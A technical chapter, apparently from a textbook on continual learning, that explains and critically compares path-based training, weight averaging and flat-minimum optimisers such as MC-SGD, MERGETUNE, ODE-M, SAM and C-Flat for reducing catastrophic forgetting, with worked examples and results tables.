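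## Training on paths and averaging weights

Penalties and projections rely on measurements made at the old solution, which become less accurate as the parameters move away. An algorithm can instead measure the loss at several points along a path between two solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the loss stays low along straight lines from the joint solution to each task's own solution. They used this finding in mode connectivity SGD (MC-SGD), which searches for a point connected to each task's solution by such a line.

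### MC-SGD

Suppose a network has finished task 1 at $w_1$. MC-SGD first trains a copy on task 2 without regard to forgetting, which gives a provisional solution $w_2$. It then looks for the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\int_0^1 \Big[L_1\big(w_1+\alpha(w-w_1)\big)+L_2\big(w_2+\alpha(w-w_2)\big)\Big]\,d\alpha.$$

The first term averages the old loss along the line from $w_1$ to $w$, and the second averages the new loss along the line from $w_2$ to $w$. The algorithm approximates each average with five equally spaced points. For later tasks, the result of the previous search replaces $w_1$, so the algorithm never checks more than two lines. It uses a small replay buffer, with one example per class per task, in place of the old data.

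If both losses are quadratic with minima of zero at $w_1$ and $w_2$, the search ends at the joint solution, as it would without the intermediate points. Each loss at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its minimum to $w$ is $\alpha^2$ times its value at $w$, so its average over the line is a third of that value. In the two-valley example, the search would move from the provisional solution at (3, 5) back to the overlap near (0, 5).

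In a real network, the intermediate points can rule out solutions on the far side of a ridge of high loss. This could matter when the buffer is small, because many parameter settings fit 100 stored images but fail on the rest of the old data. Mirzadeh and colleagues hoped that restricting the search would let the method work with fewer stored examples.

Their 2020 results after 20 tasks were the best of the methods they compared:

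| Benchmark | Plain SGD | EWC | Better replay method | Stable SGD | MC-SGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44.4% | 70.7% | 72.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 46.3% | 48.5% | 69.2% | 70.8% | 82.3% | 89.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 42.7% | 50.7% | 59.9% | 63.3% | 68.8% |

MC-SGD closed 81 to 91% of the gap between plain SGD and joint training, with average forgetting of 0.06 to 0.08. The paths account for only part of this gain, because the algorithm also uses replay and trains its provisional solutions with the settings of Stable SGD, which combines dropout with a falling learning rate. Stable SGD with replay had already reached 78.2% on Rotated MNIST in the other 2020 paper, so the paths may account for only about 4 of the 11.5 points between Stable SGD and MC-SGD. On Split CIFAR-100, MC-SGD's total lead over Stable SGD is 3.4 points,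 and each method varied by about 2 points between runs.

The search also takes a lot of compute, since every step needs gradients at about ten points instead of one. By the chain rule, the gradient at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from a fixed end to the weights being trained should be multiplied by $\alpha$. The code printed in the paper omits this factor, so it gives points near the fixed ends more weight than the objective does.

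### When the midpoint helps

Averaging the old and new solutions avoids the search and takes less computation. For example, in a model with one parameter $w$, an old loss of $w^2$ and a new loss of $(w-d)^2$, training on the new task moves $w$ from 0 to $d$ and raises the old loss from 0 to $d^2$. At the midpoint, both losses are $d^2/4$, so averaging in this example removes three quarters of the forgetting and gives up only a quarter of the improvement on the new task.

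Whether the midpoint is good enough depends on the distance and on the curvature of each loss:

| Old loss | New loss | Old loss at midpoint | New loss at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $(w-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $w^2$ | $(w-4)^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| $10w^2$ | $0.1(w-1)^2$ | 2.5 | 0.025 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint is in the shared low-loss region in the first row. In the second row, the solutions are too far apart for a shared region to exist. In the third row, a shared region exists, but the midpoint is outside it because the old loss is 100 times as sharp. Staying at 0 would give a total loss of 0.1, so averaging is worse here than not learning the new task.

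With more parameters, the shared region may not touch the line between the solutions. In the two-valley example, the midpoint between (0, 0) and (3, 5) has an old loss of about 113 and a new loss of about 313, although both losses are low near (0, 5). MC-SGD could find that point, but averaging the two solutions cannot produce it.

### Averaging a restricted copy with a free one

One way to improve the average is to choose its ingredients more carefully. Lin, Chu and Lai (2021), in *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, start from Adam-NSCL, which protects the inputs of each layer by projection but often learns new tasks poorly. For each new task they train two copies of the current network. One copy follows Adam-NSCL. The other trains freely, except that an extra loss keeps its internal features on the new images close to those of the previous network. After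 task $t$, the "linear connector" combines them:

$$w_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,w_{\text{restricted}}+\frac{1}{t}\,w_{\text{free}}.$$

This needs no old examples, only the statistics of old inputs that Adam-NSCL already stores.

The argument for averaging comes from the second-order formula. Let $\hat w_i$ minimise the loss of task $i$, let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the highest curvature of any of these losses at its minimum, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the $K$ solutions. Then

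$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i(\bar w)\lesssim\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i(\hat w_i)+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\bar w-\hat w_i\|^2.$$

The average minimises the right-hand side of the bound, which is low only when the solutions are close together. (Lin and colleagues rewrite the last term using distances between pairs of solutions. Their constant is too small for more than two tasks, but this does not affect the choice of the average.) The bound treats every direction as equally sharp, so it does not account for the problem in the third row of the table above.

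In tests where the network received the task label, the connector improved on Adam-NSCL by 5 to 6 points:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Adam-NSCL | Accuracy, connector | Intransigence, Adam-NSCL | Intransigence, connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.8% | 79.8% | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 76.0% | 80.8% | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25 tasks | 58.3% | 64.6% | 10.5 | 5.8 |

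Most of the gain came from learning new tasks better, as the intransigence on the last task shows. Forgetting changed little, though it rose from 3.7 to 5.0 points on the 20-task sequence. The connector therefore helps when projection blocks directions that the new task needs. If projection already leaves enough freedom to learn the new task, as in the two-valley example, averaging with a free copy only brings back some of the forgetting.

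Lin and colleagues also varied the mixing weight and found that accuracy changed smoothly between the two copies. On CIFAR-100, a weight near $1/t$ gave a good balance. They did not test how much of the improvement came from the extra loss on features.

### Fast and slow adapters

Averaging can also happen throughout training. *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) first examines the straight lines between successive LoRA solutions of the language model Llama-2-7B. Some points on these lines had higher average accuracy than either end, and a few did better on the newest task than the network trained on it.

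Their method, interpolation-based LoRA (I-LoRA), maintains two adapters. The fast one trains by gradient descent, and the slow one is a moving average of it:

$$w^{\text{slow}}_k=\lambda\,w^{\text{slow}}_{k-1}+(1-\lambda)\,w^{\text{fast}}_k.$$

I-LoRA also uses replay. The fast adapter trains on a mix of new and stored examples, and an additional loss keeps its internal outputs on the stored examples close to the slow adapter's.

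The model learned eight tasks in sequence, including Chinese stance detection, German news and medical exam questions. Final average accuracy was 36.3% with I-LoRA, 22.4% with ordinary replay and 21.0% with plain training. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.3 points with I-LoRA and 14.8 with ordinary replay.

Averaging is unlikely to explain all of this. If $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the slow adapter updates at every step, only about 4% of its original value remains after 310 steps, roughly one pass through a task's 5,000 examples. An average that decays this quickly cannot preserve an old solution for several tasks. The slow adapter may matter more as a teacher on the stored examples.

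I-LoRA did not protect the model's general abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, fell from 46.8% to 15.8%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. Joint training on the eight tasks lowered the score to 14.0%, so the order of the tasks was not the cause. Neither the joint training nor the replay buffer included data representing the model's earlier abilities.

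### Recovering a pretrained model with MERGETUNE

In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to restore lost abilities after fine-tuning has finished. They work with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. Fine-tuning CLIP on some classes usually makes it worse at recognising others.

Let $w_0$ be the pretrained parameters and $w_2$ the fine-tuned ones. The full MC-SGD objective would need CLIP's pretraining data, which are not public. MERGETUNE therefore continues training with

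$$L_2(w)+\lambda\|w-w_0\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[L_2\big(w_2+\alpha(w-w_2)\big)\Big].$$

The last term keeps the loss low along the line to the fine-tuned model. For the line to the pretrained model, the method only penalises distance from that model. Penalising distance would be equivalent to penalising loss along the line if the pretraining loss had the same curvature in every direction, but in trained networks whose spectra have been measured, curvature differs greatly between directions.

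In the main experiment, the starting point was CoOp, a method that fine-tunes CLIP by replacing the words of a prompt with learned vectors. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets:

| Model | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| CoOp with MERGETUNE | 80.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

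MERGETUNE recovered almost all the accuracy CoOp had lost on the other classes, but lost 1.9 points on the classes used in fine-tuning. Merging CoOp with CLIP without further training lowered the harmonic mean to 66.3% with TIES and 70.6% with DARE, two standard merging methods.

The path term seems to contribute little to this improvement. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that, for learned prompts, MERGETUNE without this term is the same as the existing method KgCoOp. KgCoOp alone has a harmonic mean of 77.0%, only 0.2 points lower. But applying MERGETUNE to a network already trained with KgCoOp raised the harmonic mean to 78.0%, so the path term and the extra training together may add up to one percentage point.

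Simple averaging worked much better when fine-tuning changed the whole model. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had an average accuracy of 53.7% on five differently composed test sets. Averaging its weights with those of the original CLIP raised this to 60.6%, and Wang and colleagues reached 62.3% with MERGETUNE. Averaging the MERGETUNE model with CLIP added another 0.6 percentage points.

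### Following a curved path

People who combine published models often have several copies of one pretrained network, each fine-tuned by someone else. In *continual merging*, these copies arrive one at a time, and an algorithm adds each to a single merged model. Lin and Kang (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*, propose ODE-M, which moves the merged model towards each new arrival along a path that can curve. (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation, the kind of equation that defines the path.)

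At each step, the algorithm starts with the straight direction $u$ towards the incoming model. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on 1,024 stored examples from earlier tasks and splits $u$ into a part along $g$ and a part perpendicular to it. The actual direction is

$$v=u_\perp+\gamma\,u_\parallel.$$

If moving along $u$ would not raise the stored loss, $\gamma$ is 1 and the move is unchanged. Otherwise, $\gamma$ limits the rate of increase to what it would be if the loss rose evenly from the current model to the incoming one. For example, if that even rate is 1.5 and moving along $u$ would raise the loss at a rate of 3, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the incoming model's loss on the stored examples is no higher than the current model's, $\gamma$ is 0 and the move becomes a projection. ODE-M therefore limits forgetting but still allows the stored loss to rise steadily.

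When model $k$ arrives, the merged model travels for a time of $1/k$, where a time of 1 would take it all the way to the incoming model. Lin and Kang tested this on sequences of up to 20 image tasks. For the smallest version of CLIP, the average accuracies were:

| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| Plain averaging | 66.3% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
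| OPCM (merging by projection) | 75.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| ODE-M | 79.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 79.8% | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| A separate model for each task | 90.4% | 89.3% | 89.8% |

ODE-M was the most accurate merging method at every sequence length, and also in two larger versions of CLIP. But it forgot more than OPCM on the longer sequences. After 20 tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 7.8 for OPCM. With eight tasks, fine-tuning one model on the tasks in sequence did just as well as ODE-M, though that requires each task's training data.

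The curve probably contributes little. Lin and Kang use time steps of 0.05, so the twentieth merge, with a travel time of 1/20, is a single straight step. On eight tasks, steps of 0.2 gave an accuracy of 78.7%, and steps of 0.001, which follow the curve much more closely, gave 80.2%. The stored examples matter far more. With only eight of them, accuracy was 62.8%, lower than that of plain averaging, which uses no data.

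### Keeping part of each displacement

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, average during the training of language models. Their training data arrive in runs of batches from a single source, such as one kind of text. Each run moves the parameters by some displacement $\Delta$, and the model keeps only a fraction of it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\lambda\Delta.$$

The optimiser's internal state moves by the same fraction. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary training.

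The method resembles a lower learning rate but is not equivalent to one. Suppose a run of plain SGD steps has learning rate $\eta$. Let $G$ be the sum of its gradients at the starting point, and let $C$ describe how the earlier steps change the later gradients. To second order, the two updates are

$$-\lambda\eta G+\lambda\eta^2C\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\lambda\eta G+\lambda^2\eta^2C,$$

with partial displacement on the left and a lower learning rate on the right. At $\lambda=0.6$, the first retains 60% of the correction $C$ and the second only 36%. The model can thus follow the new task's loss at full speed before part of the move is undone.

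Lowering the learning rate and keeping only part of each displacement gave different results in an experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and ten kinds of text. With runs of 512 batches, ordinary training reduced the average loss across all ten by 0.386 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A learning rate 0.6 times as high reduced it by 0.412, and keeping 0.6 of each displacement reduced it by 0.463. With runs of a single batch, ordinary training was best.

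Gains also appeared in fine-tuning, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on four kinds of reasoning puzzle in runs of 32 batches. The share of puzzles it solved rose by an average of 30.4 percentage points with ordinary training and 41.5 with $\lambda=0.4$. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

These two experiments repeatedly returned to the same sources, which makes retention easier than in a strict sequence of tasks. Another test used 200 different books, one after another, and measured the loss on 50 others. The best setting improved the loss 12.1% more than ordinary training at the best learning rate tested. But at the lowest learning rate, keeping only part of each displacement made the results worse. This fits the one-parameter example, in which moving back helps only if training has gone past the best compromise.

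### Testing the straight line

Most of these methods never check the loss between the solutions they combine. Another that does not is FreeMOCA, a method for classifying malicious software without stored examples. After each task, it averages the old and new weights layer by layer, and the layers that changed most retain more of their old weights. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Does training enforce a low-loss path? | Data from old tasks |
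|---|---|---|
| MC-SGD | Yes, on both lines | One example per class per task |
| MERGETUNE | Only on the line to the fine-tuned model | None |
| ODE-M | Partly, by limiting the rise in old loss | 1,024 examples |
| Linear connector | No | Statistics of layer inputs |
| I-LoRA | No | Replay buffer |
| Task Vector Descent | No | None |
| FreeMOCA | No | None |

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, separately measured the loss along the lines to test their assumption. The network first learned 50 families of malware, then five more in each of ten further tasks. On the Windows dataset, the loss barrier was 0.146 at the first change of task, 0.074 at the second and at most 0.033 after that. On the Android dataset, it started at 0.258 and was usually below 0.03 after the second change.

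The averaged networks had a related problem at first. When two networks' features do not line up, averaging can partly cancel them, so the activations vary less from one input to another. On the Android data, the variance of the activations was 59% of the value expected from the two networks at the second change of task, and 95% by the last change.

These measurements support averaging solutions that are close together, but a low barrier does not prove that the network still performs well on its old tasks. The barrier is also zero if an old task's loss rises steadily along the line.

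FreeMOCA's final accuracy was 66.3% on the Windows data, compared with 22.9% for plain training and 88.5% for joint training. Part of the improvement probably comes from changing the network less, since the first task already contains half of the families. When every layer moved only a tenth of the way to each new solution, accuracy was 51.1%. Choosing a separate fraction for each layer raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over the best single fraction.

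Models with a common starting point can still be separated by a loss barrier if training moves their parameters too far. Baumann and colleagues found no pronounced barrier between a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and versions of it fine-tuned at length on mathematics. But they found severe barriers between Qwen2.5 models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had undergone further training on the scale of pretraining.

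Averaging many models dilutes what each has learned, even when no loss barriers separate them. Suppose $K$ models start from the same parameters, and each moves in a direction that affects only its own task. Their average moves $1/K$ of the way in each direction. If the losses are quadratic, the average retains a fraction $1-(1-1/K)^2$ of the improvement on each task, which is 23% for 8 tasks and 10% for 20. Adding the full displacements to the starting parameters would instead solve every task.

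The merging experiments by Lin and Kang show a similar decline. With 8 tasks, plain averaging kept 43% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning a separate model for each task, and with 20 tasks it kept 16%. ODE-M kept 74% and 34%. The longer sequences also added different kinds of images, so dilution may not be the only cause.

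## Training each task toward a flat minimum

Penalties, projections and path constraints all act while the network is learning the new task. Researchers can also prepare the network beforehand, without any information about the next task. If training on the old task ends where the loss stays low for some distance in every direction, later training can move the weights further before the old task's loss rises much.

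Training can move the parameters to a wider part of a task's low-loss region, but it cannot widen the region itself, which depends only on the data, the network and the threshold. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ along the sharpest direction, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, and the threshold is 0.5. The parameters can then move a distance of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ before they leave the region. Reducing the curvature by a factor of four, from 100 to 25, doubles this distance from 0.1 to 0.2.

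Stable SGD sought flat minima indirectly, through dropout and the learning rate. Later methods make flatness part of what the optimiser minimises.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Most of these methods build on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed it to improve accuracy on new examples of the same task, not to prevent forgetting. SAM minimises the worst loss within a radius $\rho$ of the current parameters:

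$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the worst point exactly would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. Each update has two parts:

1. **Ascent.** Compute the gradient $g=\nabla L(w)$ and move a distance $\rho$ along it, to $w+\epsilon$ with $\epsilon=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
2. **Descent.** Compute the gradient at $w+\epsilon$, go back to $w$, and take the step from there: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$.

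The two-weight network from earlier sections, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, shows the effect. Its minima lie along the curve $ab=1$, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $a^2+b^2$. That is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) but only 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point. Here is one update from (2, 0.6), with $\rho$ and the learning rate both 0.1:

| Stage | Parameters | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0.6) | (0.12, 0.40) |
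| After the ascent step | (2.029, 0.696) | (0.286, 0.835) |
| After the descent step | (1.971, 0.517) | – |

Plain gradient descent would have used the first gradient and gone to (1.988, 0.56). Both updates mainly lower $b$, but SAM's step tilts more towards (1, 1) because it lowers $a$ by 0.34 for each unit that it lowers $b$, compared with 0.30 for plain gradient descent. SAM's ascent step has length $\rho$ however small the gradient is, so SAM keeps moving back and forth across the valley floor, and the tilt accumulates into a drift towards (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would settle at the first minimum it reached. Every minimum on the curve gives the same outputs, so in this example the drift could affect forgetting but not generalisation.

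Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the networks without SAM train for twice as many passes through the data and used their better result. SAM still lowered the error of one large image classifier on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. Since SAM improves accuracy even on a single task, it can raise average accuracy over a sequence of tasks without reducing forgetting.

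SAM's radius is also very small. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of 0.05, whereas the displacements that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured in a small digit classifier ranged from 73 to 178. The networks differ, but these displacements are more than a thousand times the radius. SAM can therefore reduce forgetting only if a minimum that is flat nearby also tends to be flat much further out.

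### Two measures of sharpness

SAM reduces what Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, call the zeroth-order measure, the largest rise in loss within the radius:

$$R^{0}=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(w+\epsilon)-L(w).$$

They propose a first-order measure based on the steepest slope within the radius:

$$R^{1}=\rho\,\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \|\nabla L(w+\epsilon)\|.$$

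The first-order value is never the lower of the two, because the loss cannot rise by more than the steepest slope times the distance. At the minimum of a quadratic loss they are $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$, so they rank quadratic minima identically. For other losses they can disagree completely, as in these three with a minimum at $x=0$ and a radius of 1:

| Loss | Zeroth-order | First-order | Curvature at 0 | Loss at $x=1.5$ |
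|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1x^2$ | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| $0.05x^{10}$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.88 |
| $0.01(1-\cos 100x)$ | 0.02 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.003 |

The two measures rank the losses in opposite orders. In the second row, the loss hardly rises within the radius but rises steeply just beyond it. The first-order measure reflects this through the slope near the edge.

The third loss is a series of tiny ripples. Zhang and colleagues, who are concerned with generalisation, treat such a minimum as sharp because it sits in a very narrow valley. This is harder to defend for forgetting, because the old loss never exceeds 0.02 wherever the parameters go. Zeroth-order sharpness is by definition the worst possible forgetting for displacements up to $\rho$, so the first-order measure can reveal further risk only for longer displacements, though real displacements are usually much longer than $\rho$.

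### Flat minima for few-shot classes

An early method, F2M, uses random noise instead of an ascent step. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on 60 classes of CIFAR-100 with plenty of images. The network then learned 40 more classes in eight sessions, with five new classes per session and five images per class.

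During the first stage, F2M adds small random noise to the parameters of the last few convolutional layers, two to four times per update, and minimises the average loss. In the later sessions it clamps the parameters, so that none can move more than a small bound from its value after the first stage. The final accuracies over all 100 classes were:

| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No flat minimum, no clamping | 6.5% |
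| Flat minimum, no clamping | 36.0% |
| Clamping only | 42.6% |
| Flat minimum and clamping | 44.7% |
| No training after the first stage | 43.8% |

Without clamping, the flat minimum seems to have prevented a lot of forgetting. Both versions tested with a flat minimum also included two adjustments to the stored class averages that the network uses for classification, so the adjustments may explain part of the benefit. With clamping, the flat minimum and the adjustments together added only 2.1 points. The complete method was less than a point better than a frozen network, since 25 images per session gave it little to learn.

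When Shi and colleagues widened the flat region by raising its bound from 0.02 to 0.08, accuracy on the first 60 classes fell from 64.7% to 62.3% before the network had learned anything new. They acknowledge that the flat region may be too small for tasks with more data.

### Flatness with gradient projection

The method in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, called FS-DGPM, adds an ascent step to Gradient Projection Memory. Let the columns of $M$ be the protected directions, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ give each an importance between 0 and 1. The method climbs within the protected directions and descends mainly outside them:

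$$v\leftarrow v+\eta_1 M\Lambda M^\top\nabla L(w+v),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta_3\,(I-M\Lambda M^\top)\,\nabla L(w+v).$$

The ascent step uses the new task's loss, and the descent step uses new and stored examples together. When the gradients of the new and stored examples agree along a protected direction, the method lowers that direction's importance so that the network can learn along it.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, projection only | Accuracy, FS-DGPM | Change on old tasks, projection only | Change on old tasks, FS-DGPM |
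|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.2% | 74.3% | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of related classes | 57.3% | 58.8% | −0.4 | −3.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | 67.4% | 70.4% | +1.5 | −2.1 |

Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but so did forgetting. Freeing protected directions probably explains most of the extra forgetting. The ascent step, which does the flattening, improved learning more than retention. When the paper removed only that step, final accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the first benchmark and 2.0 on the second, while forgetting on the second fell slightly, from 3.0 points to 2.4.

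In the same paper, adding the ascent step to ordinary replay helped more, raising average accuracy on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST from 86.2% to 90.4%.

### C-Flat

Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, penalise both kinds of sharpness by minimising $L+R^0+\gamma R^1$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the first-order term. Each C-Flat update combines two gradients:

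$$g_0=\nabla L\Big(w+\rho\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big),\qquad g_1=\nabla\|\nabla L\|\ \text{ at }\ w+\rho\frac{h}{\|h\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(g_0+\gamma g_1).$$

The first is SAM's gradient. For the second, $h=Hg/\|g\|$ is the direction in which the slope steepens fastest. A full update takes two forward and four backward passes, compared with one of each for SGD.

Bian and colleagues added C-Flat to seven existing methods that learn new classes in stages and receive no task label at test time. Some replay old images, some penalise changes in the network's outputs, and some add new layers for each task. On six benchmark settings drawn from CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, C-Flat raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy was measured after every stage and then averaged.

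Applying C-Flat at only every fifth step, and training for about 60% of the usual number of passes over the data, took slightly less time than ordinary SGD and gave 1.5 points higher accuracy.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *C-Flat++*, choose the steps automatically. At step $i$, C-Flat++ compares the squared length of the gradient with a threshold,

$$\tau_i=\frac{A}{1+e^{-k(i-i_0)}},$$

and performs the expensive update only if $\|g\|^2\ge\tau_i$. Otherwise it takes a plain SGD step. The constants $k$ and $i_0$ fix the shape of the curve, and $A$ rises or falls during training to follow the gradients. In practice, 24 to 31% of the steps used the full update. Li and colleagues compared its speed and accuracy with simpler schedules:

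| Optimiser | Images per second | Accuracy, average over stages | Accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2,717 | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| SGD, then C-Flat for the last 25% | 1,776 | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| C-Flat++ | 1,766 | 70.4% | 60.0% |
| C-Flat throughout | 939 | 70.8% | 60.2% |

C-Flat takes 2.9 times as long as SGD, and C-Flat++ takes 1.5 times as long. The automatic rule did better than using C-Flat only at the end, and was equally fast.

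Over the same seven methods and eight benchmark settings, the average gains were 0.7 to 1.9 points for C-Flat and 0.7 to 1.4 for C-Flat++. C-Flat lowered accuracy in 4 of the 56 comparisons. The worst drop was 2.6 points, when C-Flat was used with FOSTER, a method that expands the network, on a set of bird photographs.

### Climbing only along the noise

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, change the ascent step. The gradient of a small batch contains a part that it shares with the gradient of the whole dataset and a part peculiar to that batch. Their method, FLAD, estimates the shared part with a running average, subtracts it, and climbs along the remaining noise:

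$$m_t=\lambda_0 m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_0)\,g_t,\qquad \delta=\rho\,\frac{g_t-\sigma m_t}{\|g_t-\sigma m_t\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant. FLAD does the same for the first-order term and then combines the two gradients as C-Flat does.

Chen and colleagues justify this with experiments on ordinary single-task training that varied the ascent direction of the first-order method. Accuracy was best when the ascent followed the gradient noise and got worse when it followed the gradient shared across the dataset. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that sharpness-aware training works by finding the worst nearby loss, because that search should follow the dataset's gradient. Some of the method's success may instead come from how it uses noise.

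The main experiments added FLAD to six methods on four benchmark settings from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. FLAD raised accuracy, averaged over stages, in all 24 comparisons, by a median of 1.2 points. It beat C-Flat by an average of 0.7 points. The largest gain was 9.9 points, for FOSTER on CIFAR-10, but little of it came from the new ascent direction, since ordinary SAM gained 9.7 points there.

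In the same comparison, the older methods did not always help. SAM did worse than the unmodified method in 3 of the 24 cases, and C-Flat did worse in 6, a higher failure rate than Li and colleagues found. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, especially on CIFAR-10, but so are many of the gains.

FLAD needs as many passes per update as C-Flat, so removing the shared part saves no time. Using FLAD for only part of the training does save time, and in these experiments 10 to 20% of the training period was enough for a clear improvement over SGD.

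### How much flatness adds to replay and pretraining

A typical gain of about one point is much smaller than the gain from keeping old data. On the 20-task benchmarks in the first section, the better replay method beat plain SGD by 10 to 28 points while storing only one image per class per task. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

C-Flat's gains were also measured with replay. All seven methods in the comparison by Li and colleagues could keep 10 or 20 images per class, so the results provide little evidence about the strict setting with no old data. Stored images let the optimiser find parameters around which the loss on both old and new examples is flat. Without them, it flattens only the newest task's loss, and the first task's loss may no longer be flat where training on the second one ends.

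Starting from a pretrained network may produce flat minima without a special optimiser. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) trained the language model DistilBERT on five question-sorting tasks in sequence. Pretrained and randomly initialised copies began with about the same accuracy, but the pretrained copy forgot much less of the first task. Mehta and colleagues found that pretrained weights lead to flatter minima, and that adding SAM reduced forgetting further. A pretrained network may also forget less because it already has most of the features a new task needs and so has less to change.

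SAM-style training can still help a little when the network is pretrained. Li and colleagues added their optimisers to DUCT, a method that starts from a pretrained model, and trained it on six image styles in turn. Accuracy after the last style rose from 68.6% to 69.4% with C-Flat and to 70.3% with C-Flat++. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* moves the search for flatness into pretraining, the subject of the next section.

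### Better learning or less forgetting

Li and colleagues also separated accuracy on the last task from accuracy on all the earlier ones, using CIFAR-100:

| Method | Old tasks, SGD | Old tasks, C-Flat | Last task, SGD | Last task, C-Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 36.0% | 36.9% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| WA (rebalances old and new classes) | 51.5% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| MEMO (adds layers) | 56.6% | 59.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% |

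Bian and colleagues also found that three other methods improved by 0.8 to 2.9 points on old tasks and 1.0 to 2.1 points on new ones. Final performance on old tasks is therefore usually higher, but that can happen because the network learned them better initially.

Li and colleagues found that forgetting was higher than with the unmodified method in four of seven cases, but they argue that this looks worse than it is. In their example, one network's accuracy on the first task falls from 90% to 75% and another's falls from 80% to 70%, so the first network forgets more but remains more accurate. This is a good reason to prefer the first network, but its advantage comes from learning the task better, not from remembering it better. This agrees with the results for FS-DGPM. Chen and colleagues report only accuracy, so their gains could come from better learning or from less forgetting.

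### Flatness or a shorter displacement

The optimisers do find flatter minima. When MEMO learned CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time, the largest eigenvalue after 150 passes was 21.1 with SGD, 6.3 with C-Flat and 2.6 with C-Flat++. Average accuracy was 68.5%, 69.5% and 69.0% respectively, with standard deviations between runs of 1.3 to 1.7 points. The eightfold drop in the largest eigenvalue from SGD to C-Flat++ therefore came with a change in accuracy too small to distinguish from noise. However, the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to the directional curvature.

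A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a network on the old task, one with SAM and one without, until they were equally accurate. Both would then learn the new task with the same plain optimiser. The comparison would be how much the old loss rose in each copy after their parameters had moved equally far. The main experiments on C-Flat, C-Flat++ and FLAD instead apply the flat optimiser to every task and do not compare how far the parameters move.

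That distance could grow or shrink. In the two-weight example, SAM's step was about twice as long as the plain one. But the fastest version of C-Flat trains for fewer passes, which may leave the parameters closer to the old solution.

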